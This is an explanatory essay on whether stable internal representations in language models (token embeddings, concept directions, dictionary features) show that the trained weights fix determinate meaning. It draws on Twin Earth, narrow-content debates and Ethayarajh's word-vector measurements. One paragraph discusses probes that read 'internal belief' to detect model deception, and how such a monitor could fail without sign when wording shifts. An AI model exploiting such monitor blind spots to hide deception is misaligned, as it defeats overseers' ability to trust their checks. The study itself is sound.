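# Context-invariant internal representations as evidence that trained weights fix determinate meaning

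## How a language model represents words, and the argument from stability to meaning

A context-invariant internal representation is something inside a language model that stays the same, by a stated measure, when the input text changes. One candidate is the list of numbers that the model starts from at every occurrence of a given word in its vocabulary. Another is a direction in the model's internal space that corresponds to a property of the text, such as a positive tone, and stays much the same across many sentences. A third comes from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that researchers train to reconstruct a model's internal numbers from a few active items in a large dictionary. These items respond to the same sort of text across many prompts.

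This stability may be evidence that training has given the model's internal states meanings of their own, which stay the same whatever the prompt, or only that the model has absorbed the statistics of a large amount of text. The question is one for philosophers and for researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks work internally. Answering it requires some knowledge of how a model processes a word.

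### From prompt to prediction

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. The widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin 2026) gives the example "So long and thanks for", after which "all" might get a probability of .44 and "the" .33. To generate text, the system picks a word according to those probabilities, adds it to the end and runs again. Here, "prompt" means all the text the model has at a given step, including earlier turns of a conversation.

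Training sets the weights, which are the numbers that govern the model's calculation. The model repeatedly predicts the next word in an enormous body of text, and a procedure adjusts the weights to make the correct word more probable. The weights don't change after training, so Llama 3.1 405B uses the same 405 billion weights for every prompt.

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most English words stay whole, but German words are often split, as when "Energieinhalt" (energy content) becomes three tokens. The weights include a table with one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and the model looks up the row for each token in the prompt. This row, called the token embedding, is the same wherever the token appears, so the model also needs a way to mark word order. The simplest way is to add a second list of numbers that depends only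 on the token's position.

So far the neighbouring words have had no effect. They come in through attention, which Jurafsky and Martin set out step by step in the 2025 draft of their book. From each token's current list of numbers, the model computes three new lists: a query, a key and a value. It then compares the query of token i with the key of token j by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, an operation called the dot product. Dividing by the square root of d, the number of entries in a query, keeps the scores from growing too large:

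scoreᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d

A function called softmax turns the scores into positive shares, αᵢⱼ, that add up to 1. The result for token i is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its share:

outputᵢ = Σ αᵢⱼ vⱼ, for every j up to and including i

In practice the model runs many such calculations, known as attention heads, in parallel with different weights. It combines their results and adds the total to the token's existing representation. A feedforward network, which works on each token separately, then changes the representation further. According to *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026), attention moves information between tokens, and the feedforward networks introduce new information.

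Attention and a feedforward network together make one layer, and a model may have from 12 to 96 or more layers. An activation is the list of numbers for one token at one layer in one prompt. It is also called a contextual vector when the focus is on a word as it occurs in a particular text. After the last layer, the model scores the final activation against every item in the vocabulary, often by reusing the token-embedding table, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities for the next word.

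### "Bank" in two sentences

Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the need for context with the sentence "I walked along the pond, and noticed one of the trees along the bank." The word "bank" has a different meaning in this invented sentence: "I walked into the lobby, and noticed one of the cashiers inside the bank."

The model looks up the same row for "bank" in both sentences and uses the same weights to produce queries, keys and values. But "pond" and "trees" supply keys and values in one sentence, while "lobby" and "cashiers" supply them in the other, so the shares and the sums differ. The two contextual vectors for "bank" therefore already differ after the first layer, and later layers can move them further apart. The weights fix the starting row and the whole rule for changing it, but the vector that the rule produces depends on the prompt.

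Most current models are decoder-only, which means that a mask blocks every token from drawing on later ones, as *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains. The contextual vector for "bank" is therefore the same at every layer in "The bank was muddy" and "The bank was robbed", because the two sentences are identical up to that word. Only the activations for later words differ. Jurafsky and Martin note that activations near the top of the network usually represent the next token more than the current one, because the last layer has to produce a prediction. A "contextual vector for 'bank'" taken from there may depend a good deal on what is likely to follow "bank".

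The word "bank" has a single row, which is used for both riversides and financial institutions. In *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy*, the philosopher Jumbly Grindrod (2024) examined another ambiguous word, "rock", in BERT, an early model that draws on words to both the left and the right. He found "stone" and "boulder" among the nearest neighbours of the token embedding for "rock", along with "pop" and "punk", so the row seems to lie somewhere between the word's geological and musical senses.

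### Vectors, directions and cosine similarity

"Nearest" has an exact meaning here. A vector is a list of numbers, and a list of two numbers marks a point on graph paper, or an arrow from the origin to that point. Real models use hundreds or thousands of numbers per token, but suppose a model used only two, and the token embedding of "bank" was (3, 3). In the pond sentence, the layers add (2, −2), giving a contextual vector of (5, 1). In the lobby sentence, they add (−2, 2), giving (1, 5).

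The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows, the dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

cosine(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at a right angle, and −1 when they point in opposite directions, whatever their lengths. The dot product of the two contextual vectors is 5 × 1 + 1 × 5 = 10, and each has length √26, so their cosine is 10/26, or about .38. Each has a cosine of about .83 with the token embedding. Jurafsky and Martin apply the formula to real counts of how often certain words occur near "pie", "data" and "computer" in Wikipedia. They find that "information" has a cosine of .996 with "digital" and .018 with "cherry".

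A direction is an arrow whose length is ignored. In the invented space, the direction (1, −1) has a dot product of 4 with the pond vector, −4 with the lobby vector, and 0 with the bare token embedding. If riverside uses of "bank" generally had positive dot products with it and financial uses had negative ones, it would be a concept direction, a line along which examples with some property separate from examples without it. A probe is a simple classifier that detects the property from activations in this way.

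A high cosine between two occurrences of a word means little unless it is compared with the cosine between unrelated words. For example, adding (20, 20) to both contextual vectors for "bank" gives (25, 21) and (21, 25), which have a cosine of about .98. By that measure "bank" now hardly varies with context, yet the scores along (1, −1) are still 4 and −4, so a probe would tell the two uses apart as easily as before. Real activations behave somewhat like this. In the final layer of BERT and other models, even two randomly chosen words can have a cosine close to 1, according to the textbook's chapter *Masked Language Models*.

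### The argument in five premises

Grindrod treats the token embedding as something like a word's standing meaning, the meaning it has before anyone uses it on a particular occasion. Interpretability researchers, for their part, give directions and dictionary items names such as "positive sentiment" or "Golden Gate Bridge". It is a short step from either practice to the thought that the weights themselves settle what these things mean. Written out, the reasoning goes like this:

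1. Some internal item recurs across prompts.
2. It recurs because of what training put into the weights.
3. It makes the same contribution wherever it occurs.
4. That contribution is semantic.
5. The content contributed is determinate: one assignment of meaning is correct and its rivals are wrong.

Conclusion: the weights fix determinate meaning.

A table lookup guarantees premise 1 for token embeddings. But an untrained table filled with random numbers would also give "bank" the same row in every prompt, so the premise proves little about meaning here.

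Premise 2 also requires that training account for what recurs, and for token embeddings there is good evidence that it does. Grindrod and Grindrod (2025), in *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, took the token embeddings of RoBERTa-base, a small open model with 50,265 vocabulary items and 768 numbers for each, and used an algorithm to sort them into 200 clusters. After reading through the clusters, they discounted 74, mostly collections of symbols and word fragments or very small groups, and listed 67 as clear cases of grouping by meaning, including body parts, family relations and time zones. A table of random numbers would not group words this way. The case is weaker for concept directions and dictionary items, because even their recurrence has to be established by measurement, and a set of test prompts may produce the same item simply because the prompts resemble one another.

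Premise 3 requires a word to make the same semantic contribution wherever it occurs, and having the same token embedding each time doesn't guarantee that. A semantic contribution is what a part adds to the content of any whole in which it occurs. The token embedding puts the same numbers into every calculation, but Grindrod stresses that attention is almost certain to modify them and that nothing in the architecture limits how. Text outside the sentence can also change the result. The contextual vectors for "Birds fly" change if "London is the capital of France" comes first, although on most accounts the sentence means the same thing. A defender of the argument therefore has to find something constant in what the word adds to each result.

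For premise 4, Grindrod openly assumes that language models interpret the sentences they receive and that the interpretation is in the contextual vectors. On these assumptions, he answers the objection that token embeddings have no meaning because they merely summarise how words are distributed in text. He replies that attention turns vectors into vectors of the same kind, so anyone who denies meaning to its input for that reason must also deny it to its output. The reply has no force against a critic who is willing to deny meaning to both.

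Grindrod and Grindrod rule out one deflationary possibility, that the token embeddings are mere placeholders and all the semantic information enters later. Their clusters of embeddings also show how hard it is to say what counts as semantic. One contains "Trump", "Obama" and "Putin", but that these people are politicians is arguably a fact about the world rather than part of what their names mean.

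Premise 5 adds a further requirement, that the content be determinate. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, ask what would make an internal state represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. The same question arises for the invented direction (1, −1). In the two sentences about a bank, it separates riversides from financial institutions, but it separates outdoor scenes from indoor ones equally well, and text containing "pond" from text containing "cashiers". If the direction has a determinate content, something must make one of these descriptions right and the others wrong.

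The conclusion also does not follow from the premises. Even if the weights are responsible for the item, as premise 2 states, its content might also depend on the people who wrote the training text or on the world they were writing about. Read strictly, the conclusion is about narrow content, which is content that a system's internal state fixes regardless of its surroundings. Supporting that conclusion would require a stronger version of premise 2.

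### The rival view, and what hangs on it

On the rival view, the recurring items are only statistical regularities. Its defenders can accept premises 1 and 2, and even that an item has the same effect on the model's predictions in every prompt, but they reject premise 4. The way models learn gives them a case. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the training objective as predicting the next token in a sequence from the tokens before it. Words that occur in similar surroundings call for similar predictions, so one would expect "stone" and "boulder" to end up near "rock" whether or not anything in the model is about rocks. A regularity can also be a representation, so the dispute is over whether the items are only regularities. Williams and colleagues leave open whether language models represent causal information about real-world entities or just syntactic and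 distributional properties of words.

Whether context-invariant representations fix determinate meaning matters to anyone who labels a model's internal states and relies on the labels. One major hope for interpretability is to detect deception from a model's activations when its output gives no sign of it. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell presented evidence that a probe could read from activations whether a statement was true, and described their project as extracting the model's "internal belief". The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann then found that existing probes generalised badly. They also argued that a state which carries information counts as a belief only if the model uses it to produce behaviour suited to its content. Suppose a monitoring team has labelled a direction "the model takes this to be false". The team can rely on the label in untested conversations if the direction means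 that in every prompt. But if the direction only tracks wording that false statements in the test set happened to share, the label will fail when the wording changes, and the monitor's readings will give no sign of the failure.

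## What it would be for weights to fix a meaning

Once training is over, the weights fix a function from prompts to activations, so "I walked along the pond" produces the same activations every time. Nobody in the dispute denies this, and it would be just as true of random weights.

But a determinate calculation need not have a determinate subject. A spreadsheet that adds up a column gives exactly one total, but the arithmetic doesn't settle whether the total is pounds or passengers. The philosopher David Chalmers makes a similar distinction for neural networks in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). AI researchers often call any internal pattern of activity a representation, but he keeps the word for patterns that stand for something, such as Paris, cats or happiness. Finding out which algorithm a network runs is a different project from finding out what its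 states stand for. He suggests that a network's passing judgements would be in its activations and its lasting beliefs, such as that Paris is the capital of France, in its weights. This doesn't settle what would make a pattern in the weights a belief about Paris.

The argument from stability works only if the weights fix a meaning on their own. Philosophers test such claims by asking whether meaning would change if a thinker's surroundings changed but everything inside the thinker stayed the same.

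### Twin Earth with two copies of a model

In *The meaning of 'meaning'*, Putnam (1975) imagines a planet called Twin Earth that is almost exactly like Earth. The liquid that people there call "water" has a long chemical formula, which he shortens to XYZ. It tastes like water, quenches thirst and fills the lakes. In 1750 nobody on either planet knows enough chemistry to tell the two liquids apart. Oscar, who lives on Earth, and his counterpart on Twin Earth may have the same feelings, thoughts and inner monologue. Yet Oscar's word "water" applies to H₂O and his twin's applies to XYZ.

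Putnam thinks that the word "water" did not cover both liquids even in 1750. Someone who points at a glass and says "this is water" intends the word to apply to whatever is the same liquid as most of what people around him call "water", and it can take a lot of science to discover whether two samples are the same liquid. An Earth speaker in 1750 who called XYZ "water" would have been wrong, although no one could have shown it then.

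Putnam was attacking the pair of assumptions that knowing what a word means is just being in a certain psychological state, and that a word's meaning determines what it applies to. If both were true, the twins' words would have to apply to the same liquid. He concluded that meanings "just ain't in the head". He also gave an everyday example. He could not tell an elm from a beech and had the same concept of both, but his word "elm" still applied only to elms.

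What someone believes can depend on how other people use a word, just as it can depend on chemistry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* describes Tyler Burge's case of a man who believes that he has arthritis in his thigh. The belief is false, because arthritis is a disease of the joints. Burge argues that if the same man, unchanged on the inside, had lived in a community that used "arthritis" for rheumatoid ailments in general, he would have had a different belief, which could be true. Content that depends partly on the surroundings is called broad. Narrow content would have to stay the same through all such changes, so any exact duplicate of the man would share it.

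A language model suits the experiment better than Oscar. The human body is mostly water, so Oscar's twin cannot be an exact duplicate, whereas anyone can copy a model's weights exactly. Suppose a company trains a model only on text from before 1750, runs one copy on Earth and sends another to Twin Earth. Both copies read "The lake is full of water" and compute identical activations. If Putnam's reasoning carries over, the first copy's state for "water" is about H₂O, and the second copy's may come to be about XYZ once people on Twin Earth have used it to talk about their own lakes for long enough.

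The exported model's state for "water" may also still be about H₂O. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the content of a thought depends partly on where the thinker acquired it, so flying Oscar to Twin Earth would not immediately change what he is thinking about. Similarly, the people who wrote the exported model's training text drank H₂O. A stricter version of the experiment removes this doubt by having each planet train its own model with the same procedure, on texts that happen to match word for word. The weights come out identical, but one model learned from people writing about H₂O and the other from people writing about XYZ. On Putnam's reasoning, the two states for "water" differ in content, and no measurement inside either network could reveal the difference.

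The cut-off at 1750 matters because text on today's web often states that water is H₂O. An expert chemist's duplicate on Twin Earth, whose beliefs are explicitly about H₂O, has beliefs about H₂O even there, and a current model may be more like the chemist than like Oscar. The experiment does not work for some words. Chalmers, in *Twenty-First Excursus*, contrasts "water" with "zero", which applies to the same thing for both twins as long as neither defers to other people's usage.

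Some philosophers reject Putnam's verdict even for "water". Gabriel Segal points out that people have reasoned and acted with concepts such as phlogiston and ghosts, though these concepts refer to nothing. If such concepts have content that doesn't depend on the environment, the concept of water may too.

### Rules that take a context and give a content

Other philosophers accept that ordinary content is broad but think that twins also share a narrow kind. Jerry Fodor argued that people act as they do because of what they believe and want, and twins would act alike in the same environment, so the content that explains their actions should be something they share. The two copies of the model also behave alike, since the same prompt gives the same output probabilities on both planets. Burge replied that scientists often classify things by their normal surroundings. A heart and a similar organ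 whose function is to pump waste are different organs, even if a surgeon could successfully swap them.

David Kaplan's account of words like "I" suggests what the twins might share. "I" refers to Ana when Ana says it and to Ben when Ben says it, though both are using the word with the same meaning. Kaplan therefore separated a word's content, which here changes with the speaker, from its character, a rule that takes a context of use and gives a content:

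character(context) = content

For "I", the rule picks out whoever is speaking. Kaplan did not use his scheme to explain cases like "water". Chalmers notes in *The Components of Content* (2002) that names and natural-kind words have the same content in every context on Kaplan's account. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Two-Dimensional Semantics* calls his account local, meaning that it does not apply to every kind of expression.

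Fodor and Stephen White extended the idea to thoughts. In Fodor's version, the narrow content of a thought is a function from contexts to broad contents, where a context includes the thinker's history. Oscar and his twin share a function that gives a content about H₂O for a thinker who has lived among H₂O and a content about XYZ for one who has lived among XYZ.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works this out for a case where Oscar looks at a beaker of clear liquid and thinks "that beaker contains water". Each row of the table below is a context, and the last three columns give the truth value of the resulting content in three possible situations.

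| Context | Content of the thought | Beaker holds XYZ | Beaker holds H₂O | Beaker holds sulphuric acid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscar learned "water" among XYZ; the beaker holds XYZ | There is XYZ in the beaker | **True** | False | False |
| Oscar learned "water" among H₂O; the beaker holds H₂O | There is H₂O in the beaker | False | **True** | False |
| Oscar learned "water" among H₂O; the beaker holds acid | There is H₂O in the beaker | False | True | **False** |

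Fodor's narrow content is the whole pairing of contexts with contents. It is neither true nor false by itself, because it has no truth conditions without a context. Fodor later gave up narrow content because of this problem. The diagonal, in bold, avoids it by giving the truth value of Oscar's thought in whichever situation he is actually in, and Oscar doesn't need to know any chemistry. Roughly, the thought is true if the beaker holds the same clear liquid as the lakes around him.

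Chalmers reaches a similar pattern in a different way. We can think about a world whose lakes hold XYZ in two ways. We can suppose that the actual world has turned out like that, in which case water is XYZ. Or we can suppose that the lakes actually hold H₂O and ask what would have been true if they had held XYZ instead. On the usual view, water would still have been H₂O, and the liquid in the lakes would only have looked like water. Chalmers calls a thought's pattern of answers for worlds considered as actual its epistemic intension, and its pattern for worlds considered as counterfactual its subjunctive intension.

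Oscar and his twin have different subjunctive intensions for "water", because Oscar's picks out H₂O in every possible world and his twin's picks out XYZ. Their epistemic intensions match. If either of them came to accept that the liquid in his lakes had always been XYZ, he ought to conclude that water was XYZ. The same would be true of a brain in a vat that duplicated Oscar's. Chalmers therefore argues that the epistemic intension is narrow and has truth conditions of its own.

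### What a constant activation leaves open

Accounts like these remove one easy objection to fixed meaning, that activations change from prompt to prompt, because a fixed rule may give different values in different contexts. If Ana says "I am hungry" in one prompt and Ben says it in another, the activations for "I" may well differ, and a model that followed Kaplan's rule would need a difference like this to keep track of who was hungry. Contextualists about word meaning have their own views on how many other words vary as "I" does.

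The same accounts also raise a problem for the argument from stability. Suppose Ana and Ben each open a new conversation with the same model, and each prompt contains only the sentence "I am hungry". The activations are identical at every layer. If those activations have the content of the sentence, they are about Ana in one conversation and about Ben in the other. Finding the same activations for a million more users would therefore not show that the content had stayed the same.

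The two conversations differ in their deployment context, which is the surroundings in which people use the model, including the users themselves, their linguistic community and the physical world. The model processes the prompt, which may leave out much of this context. A prompt that begins "You are on Twin Earth, where the lakes hold XYZ" will change the activations but not the deployment context, because the computer is still on Earth.

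An experimenter might run 10,000 sentences through a model and find that some direction in its activations holds steady. This varies the prompt but may not vary the deployment context at all. Running the model somewhere else would not help, because the same weights and prompt give the same activations anywhere. The experiment can therefore show how the model responds to text, but not whether the content of the response depends on anything besides the text and the weights.

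The ordinary English verb "to table" provides another case. In Britain, tabling a motion means putting it forward for discussion, whereas in the United States it means setting it aside. If one copy of a model in Westminster and another in Washington are given the sentence "The committee tabled the motion", their activations will be identical. Someone who follows Burge could say that the content of those activations differs with the community using the model. An opponent could say that the model learned from both countries' texts, so its state has the same ambiguous content in both cities. The two would agree about every activation but disagree about which surroundings help determine its content.

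### Does every mark have such a function?

A defender of the argument might claim only that the weights fix narrow content in Fodor's sense, a function that determines a content given the surroundings. But such functions are very easy to come by. The sentence "Water is wet" could, in some possible language, mean that dogs have fur. So there is a function that maps English speakers to a content about water and speakers of the other language to a content about dogs. The marks on the page have this function simply because they are marks, and a scratch on a rock has a function of the same kind.

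Ned Block raised this problem for Fodor, and Block and Robert Stalnaker later developed it. To say what a thought would mean in another context, one has to say what counts as the same thought there. If only its form must stay the same, the function for "water" will give steel in some contexts. If its broad content must stay the same, the function always gives H₂O, and the twins no longer share that function. If its narrow content must stay the same, the function gives the right answers, but one can apply this requirement only if one already knows what the narrow content is.

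With a language model, we could also keep the whole set of weights the same. A state would then have to keep its causal links with every other state, which is far more than a scratch has to do. White's proposal for human thoughts similarly requires a functional duplicate of the thinker in each context. Block objected that on this proposal two people who differ in any functional respect can never share a narrow content, and that all of a person's narrow contents change whenever she learns something. Applied to models, this would mean that one more step of training changes the narrow content of every state, so a label on a direction would be out of date as soon as the developer updated the model.

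Chalmers replies that these objections work only against contextual dependence, where one puts a thought into a context and asks what it would mean there. With epistemic dependence, one takes the thought as it is, supposes that the world is a certain way, and asks whether the thought is then true. For the thought "someone is thinking", a contextual rule assigns "true" wherever the thought occurs and assigns no value to a lifeless world, because the thought does not occur there. The epistemic intension, however, is false in the lifeless world. Since the thought never has to be moved to another context, there is no need to decide what to keep the same, and languages in which "water" means something else are irrelevant.

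The reply gives the argument about weights only limited help. Chalmers defines epistemic intensions by what an ideal reasoner could conclude a priori, starting from the subject's own thought. A scratch on a rock has no epistemic intension because nobody is thinking with it. Whether an activation has one depends on whether the model has thoughts that stand in rational relations to one another, which is close to asking whether its states have content at all. Chalmers wrote in 2002 that nobody could yet explain epistemic content in naturalistic terms. His own view was that a subject's functional organisation and conscious experience together determine it. Identical weights may give two models the same functional organisation, but whether a model has any conscious experience is a separate dispute. Quine and Kripke also raise more general doubts about whether such facts single out one meaning.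 How a model reasons about unfamiliar suppositions would be some evidence here, but the mere recurrence of an activation would not.

### Mirror Man

Juhani Yli-Vakkuri and John Hawthorne argue in *Narrow content* that no content is both narrow and theoretically useful. Assigning narrow contents is trivially easy, as they point out in *Précis of narrow content* (2020), because if every thought is given the same content, duplicates will share it. To be useful, an assignment must meet some further condition. One natural condition is that a thought's content, together with the circumstances in which it occurs, should determine its actual truth value.

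They then try to find circumstances that would do this. Two duplicates sit in identical offices, each thinking "I am in room 250", and only one of them is right. Their thoughts have the same narrow content and they are in the same world, so the circumstances must include who is thinking. Loop Lady's inner life repeats endlessly, and a thought that is true in one cycle may be false in the next, so the circumstances must include the time. Mirror Man has two matching thoughts at once, one in each half of his perfectly symmetrical brain. Both are of the form "that is human", but one is about a person on his left and the other about a wax figure on his right. One thought is true and the other false, even though the world, the thinker and the time are the same.

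Adding the thought itself to the circumstances would distinguish the two cases. But then one could assign every thought the same content and explain every difference in truth value by the circumstances, so content would have no explanatory role.

Jerzak (2020), in *Review of Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne's Narrow Content*, calls Mirror Man "a formidable stumbling-block" for internalists, the philosophers who defend narrow content. Some have replied that the halves of his brain are not exact duplicates, or that they amount to two thinkers, but Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne have further examples meant to avoid these replies. *Reflections on Mirror Man* (2021) distinguishes five readings of the case and argues that none refutes internalism. Sawyer (2020), in *The nature of content*, objects that Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne fail to separate thoughts involving words like "I", whose reference shifts with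 the context, from other thoughts. Byrne (2020), in *Comment on Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne, Narrow Content*, also dislikes their framework, but he thinks a more traditional one would strengthen the case against internalism.

Bourget and Mendelovici (2021), in *Is Narrow Content's "Narrow Content" Narrow Content?*, object that the framework leaves out representation. One can assign "2 + 2 = 4" to every thought, but someone who thinks that it is sunny is not representing that 2 + 2 = 4, so that is not the content of her thought. They also deny that narrow content has to be the same in exact duplicates. It might depend on which particular experience or neural event occurs, not only on its kind, without depending on anything outside the thinker. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne call such content quasi-narrow and doubt that it is of much interest.

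Language models are often in Mirror Man's situation, because a company can run the same weights in thousands of conversations at once. Suppose Ana and Ben type "My cat is asleep" at the same moment, and only Ana's cat is asleep. If the thinker is the model, it is in two identical states at the same time, one true and one false. A defender of narrow content could count each run as a separate thinker. The weights and the prompt could then still fix the content, and the difference in truth value would be due to the difference in thinker. Making the content itself depend on the run would not help the argument from stability, because both runs use the same weights.

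Bourget and Mendelovici's point about representation applies to models even if they are right about Mirror Man. Anyone can write down a function from a model's states to contents, and the weights will determine which states the function applies to. But we need a reason to think the states represent those contents.

### Looking outside the network

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, look for that reason outside the machine. In their example, a bank turns down Lucie's mortgage application because an AI system called SmartCredit gave her a credit score of 550. Lucie wants to know what makes the number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her a diagram of the network, which has ten layers of 128 neurons and about 150,000 weighted connections, and lets her watch the calculation. When she points to a neuron in the middle whose output begins with 13,483 and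 asks what that number means, the bank can only offer more arithmetic.

SmartCredit's training is more informative. Its programmers trained the network on millions of old cases, each scored by a human credit assessor, until its outputs came close to the assessors' scores. The same initial program, trained on other data, could have become a system for judging people's political affiliation or favourite films.

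Cappelen and Dever propose an externalist account, which uses facts outside an AI system to explain what its states are about. They start from the idea that SmartCredit's outputs are about risk because of the system's causal history. They then adapt Kripke's theory of reference, because existing externalist theories are too closely tied to human beings. If this approach is right, we can't find out what a state is about by examining the system's internal computation, however regular it is.

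One could object that SmartCredit's history affects its outputs only through the weights, so the weights should be enough to fix its meaning. Chalmers distinguishes what causes a thinker's epistemic content from what constitutes it, and says the environment is only among the causes. An externalist holds that history is part of what constitutes content, so identical weights with different histories can have different contents. Both positions allow that training caused the stable direction, so finding that direction is consistent with either.

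Content can be determinate even if externalism is true. If a model learned "water" from people who lived among H₂O, its state for the word might be about H₂O and nothing else. But comparing the model's activations across prompts cannot show what its training history contributes to that content, because the history is the same for every prompt.

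## Word vectors: how much stays the same from sentence to sentence

Comparing activations across prompts can show how much of them stays the same, but not where their content comes from. The measured amount depends partly on which prompts one compares. In a decoder-only model, later words can't affect the activations for an earlier word, so a researcher who tested only sentences that begin "The bank was" would find identical activations for "bank" every time. A researcher who used whole web pages would see them vary.

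How much stays the same also depends on the measure. Invariance is sameness in some respect across some range of prompts, and two word vectors can be the same in one respect and different in another.

### Ways of staying the same

The strictest standard requires every number in the vector to stay the same from sentence to sentence. Token embeddings meet this standard, but contextual vectors mostly don't. A looser standard requires only that the vector's direction stay the same, regardless of its length.

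A probe may give the same reading for vectors that point in quite different directions. Suppose the probe takes the dot product with (1, −1), the invented direction that separated riverside uses of "bank" from financial ones. It gives 4 for both (5, 1) and (1, −3), although their cosine is only about .12. Zhao, Dufter and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing*, trained probes of this general kind on BERT and could infer a word's semantic class very accurately from the top layer. But a probe learns from labelled examples, so it may pick up information that the model doesn't use. That information may also not stand out in the model's own geometry, as Marques, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation*.

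Two vectors can also have the same causal effect. Researchers test this with activation patching, in which they copy the activation for a word from one prompt into another, let the model finish its calculation, and see whether its predictions change. If the predictions don't change, the two activations are interchangeable at that point, even if they look different.

Relations between vectors can stay the same even when every vector changes. Rotating the invented space by ninety degrees turns (5, 1) into (−1, 5) and (1, 5) into (−5, 1). The cosine between the two is still .38, and every word keeps its nearest neighbours. These relations are therefore useful for comparing layers or models, whose dimensions need not correspond.

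### Ethayarajh's measurements

Ethayarajh (2019), *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, is the founding study of how much word vectors vary. It covers BERT and GPT-2, which have 12 layers each, and ELMo, a two-layer model of an older design. The sentences came from the SemEval tasks of 2012 to 2016, in which research teams competed to judge how similar pairs of sentences were. Many words recur in these sentences, such as "dog", which appears in one about a panda dog running on the road and another about a dog trying to get bacon off his back. Ethayarajh excluded words that appeared in fewer than five different contexts.

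One of the measures is self-similarity, the average cosine between a word's vectors in different sentences, taken at a single layer. For n occurrences with vectors v₁ to vₙ:

SelfSim = (1 / (n² − n)) Σ cos(vⱼ, vₖ), for every j ≠ k

If a layer took no account of context, the self-similarity of every word would be 1.

The other main measure, maximum explainable variance, indicates how well a single fixed vector could stand in for all the occurrences. The n vectors form the rows of a matrix, and a standard calculation finds a set of perpendicular directions, the first of which captures as much of the rows' total squared length as any one direction can. The singular values, σ₁, σ₂ and so on, give the amount along each direction:

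MEV = σ₁² / Σ σᵢ²

An MEV of 1 means that all the vectors lie on one line.

Both measures need a correction because contextual vectors lie in a narrow cone, a property called anisotropy. In GPT-2, two randomly chosen words had an average cosine similarity of about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, and almost 1 in the last layer. Ethayarajh therefore calculated each measure for 1,000 random word occurrences at the same layer and subtracted the result from the original score.

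After this correction, self-similarity fell towards the upper layers in all three models, and in the last layer of GPT-2 it was close to 0. On average, the vectors for two occurrences of the same word were still more alike than those for two different words.

The vectors for words like "the", "of" and "to" varied most. These words have few senses, so Ethayarajh concluded that the variety of contexts a word appears in matters more than its ambiguity, and that the models do not simply choose from a short list of senses for each word. *LLM-Microscope* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) found that articles and punctuation marks carry a surprising amount of information about the surrounding text. Removing them lowered models' scores on MMLU, a set of exam questions, and on BABILong-4k, a test of reasoning over long texts. The vector for "the" may therefore vary so much because the model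 uses that position to hold information about what it has read so far. If so, a large change in the vector would not indicate any change in what "the" means.

The study's best-known result, from the second measure, is that after the correction a single fixed vector could explain, on average, less than 5% of the variance in a word's contextual vectors in every layer of every model.

### What "less than 5%" means

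A word's vector can stay mostly the same from sentence to sentence even when its corrected figures are close to zero, because the correction subtracts the average for random words. A corrected figure of .05 therefore doesn't mean that 95% of the vector is new in each sentence. Suppose a word occurs twice, with the vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their cosine is (9 − 1)/10, or .8. The horizontal direction captures 9 + 9 = 18 of their total squared length of 20, so the explained share is .9. If random words at this layer have an average cosine of .75 and an explained share of .87, the corrected figures are .05 and .03.

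| | The word | Random words | Corrected figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cosine | .80 | .75 | .05 |
| Explained share | .90 | .87 | .03 |

Both vectors contain (3, 0), which accounts for 90% of their squared length, even though an explained share of 3% makes the word look almost entirely contextual. The corrected figure subtracts a baseline, so it leaves out whatever the word has in common with words in general. This is reasonable, because a component that every word shares can't distinguish "dog" from "cat". But the subtraction also limits how high a word can score. With a baseline of .87, a word with exactly the same vector in every sentence would score only .13. In the last layer of GPT-2, random words have a cosine of almost 1, so no word could have had a corrected self-similarity much above 0, and the low score there is partly a product of the correction.

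The result also depends on whether the calculation centres the vectors by first subtracting their average. Statisticians usually do this before looking for the direction that explains the most variance. *The Effect of Data Centering on PCA Models* (Gallagher, O'Sullivan and Palacios, 2020) explains that without centring, the first direction also has to account for the average, so it captures a much larger share.

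Centring subtracts the mean, so it turns (3, 1) and (3, −1) into (0, 1) and (0, −1). It gives the same result for (300, 1) and (300, −1), even though those two vectors are nearly identical relative to their length. A score computed after centring therefore can't be used to measure how well one fixed vector would replace all the originals.

Ethayarajh's formula does not centre the vectors. According to a Stanford AI Lab summary of the work, a fixed vector would explain 100% of the variance for a word whose vector did not change with context. This also implies uncentred vectors, since centring would leave such a word with no variance to explain.

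The reported numbers, however, are hard to reconcile with the formula. According to the paper, the average explained share was below 5% in every layer of BERT and ELMo, even before the correction. If vectors have equal lengths and are not centred, their explained share cannot be lower than their average cosine. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found average cosines of .22 to .51 between random tokens in layers 2 to 12 of BERT. Occurrences of the same word should be more alike than that, so the uncorrected share should be well above .2. Perhaps the vectors were centred at some stage, or the calculation differed from the formula in another way. In either case, the 5% figure is a poor guide to how much of a word's vector stays the same.

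Haket and Daniels (2024), in *BERT's Conceptual Cartography*, applied the same measures to 24 words in recorded British conversations, using the last layer of a larger version of BERT. For "duty", the explained share was .06, which they took to support Ethayarajh's view that a fixed vector would be a poor substitute. But they centred the vectors, so this figure describes only how uses of "duty" vary around their average. Their corrected self-similarity scores are more informative. "Duty" scored lowest of the 24 words, at .17, so every word they tested was more similar to itself across sentences than random words were to each other.

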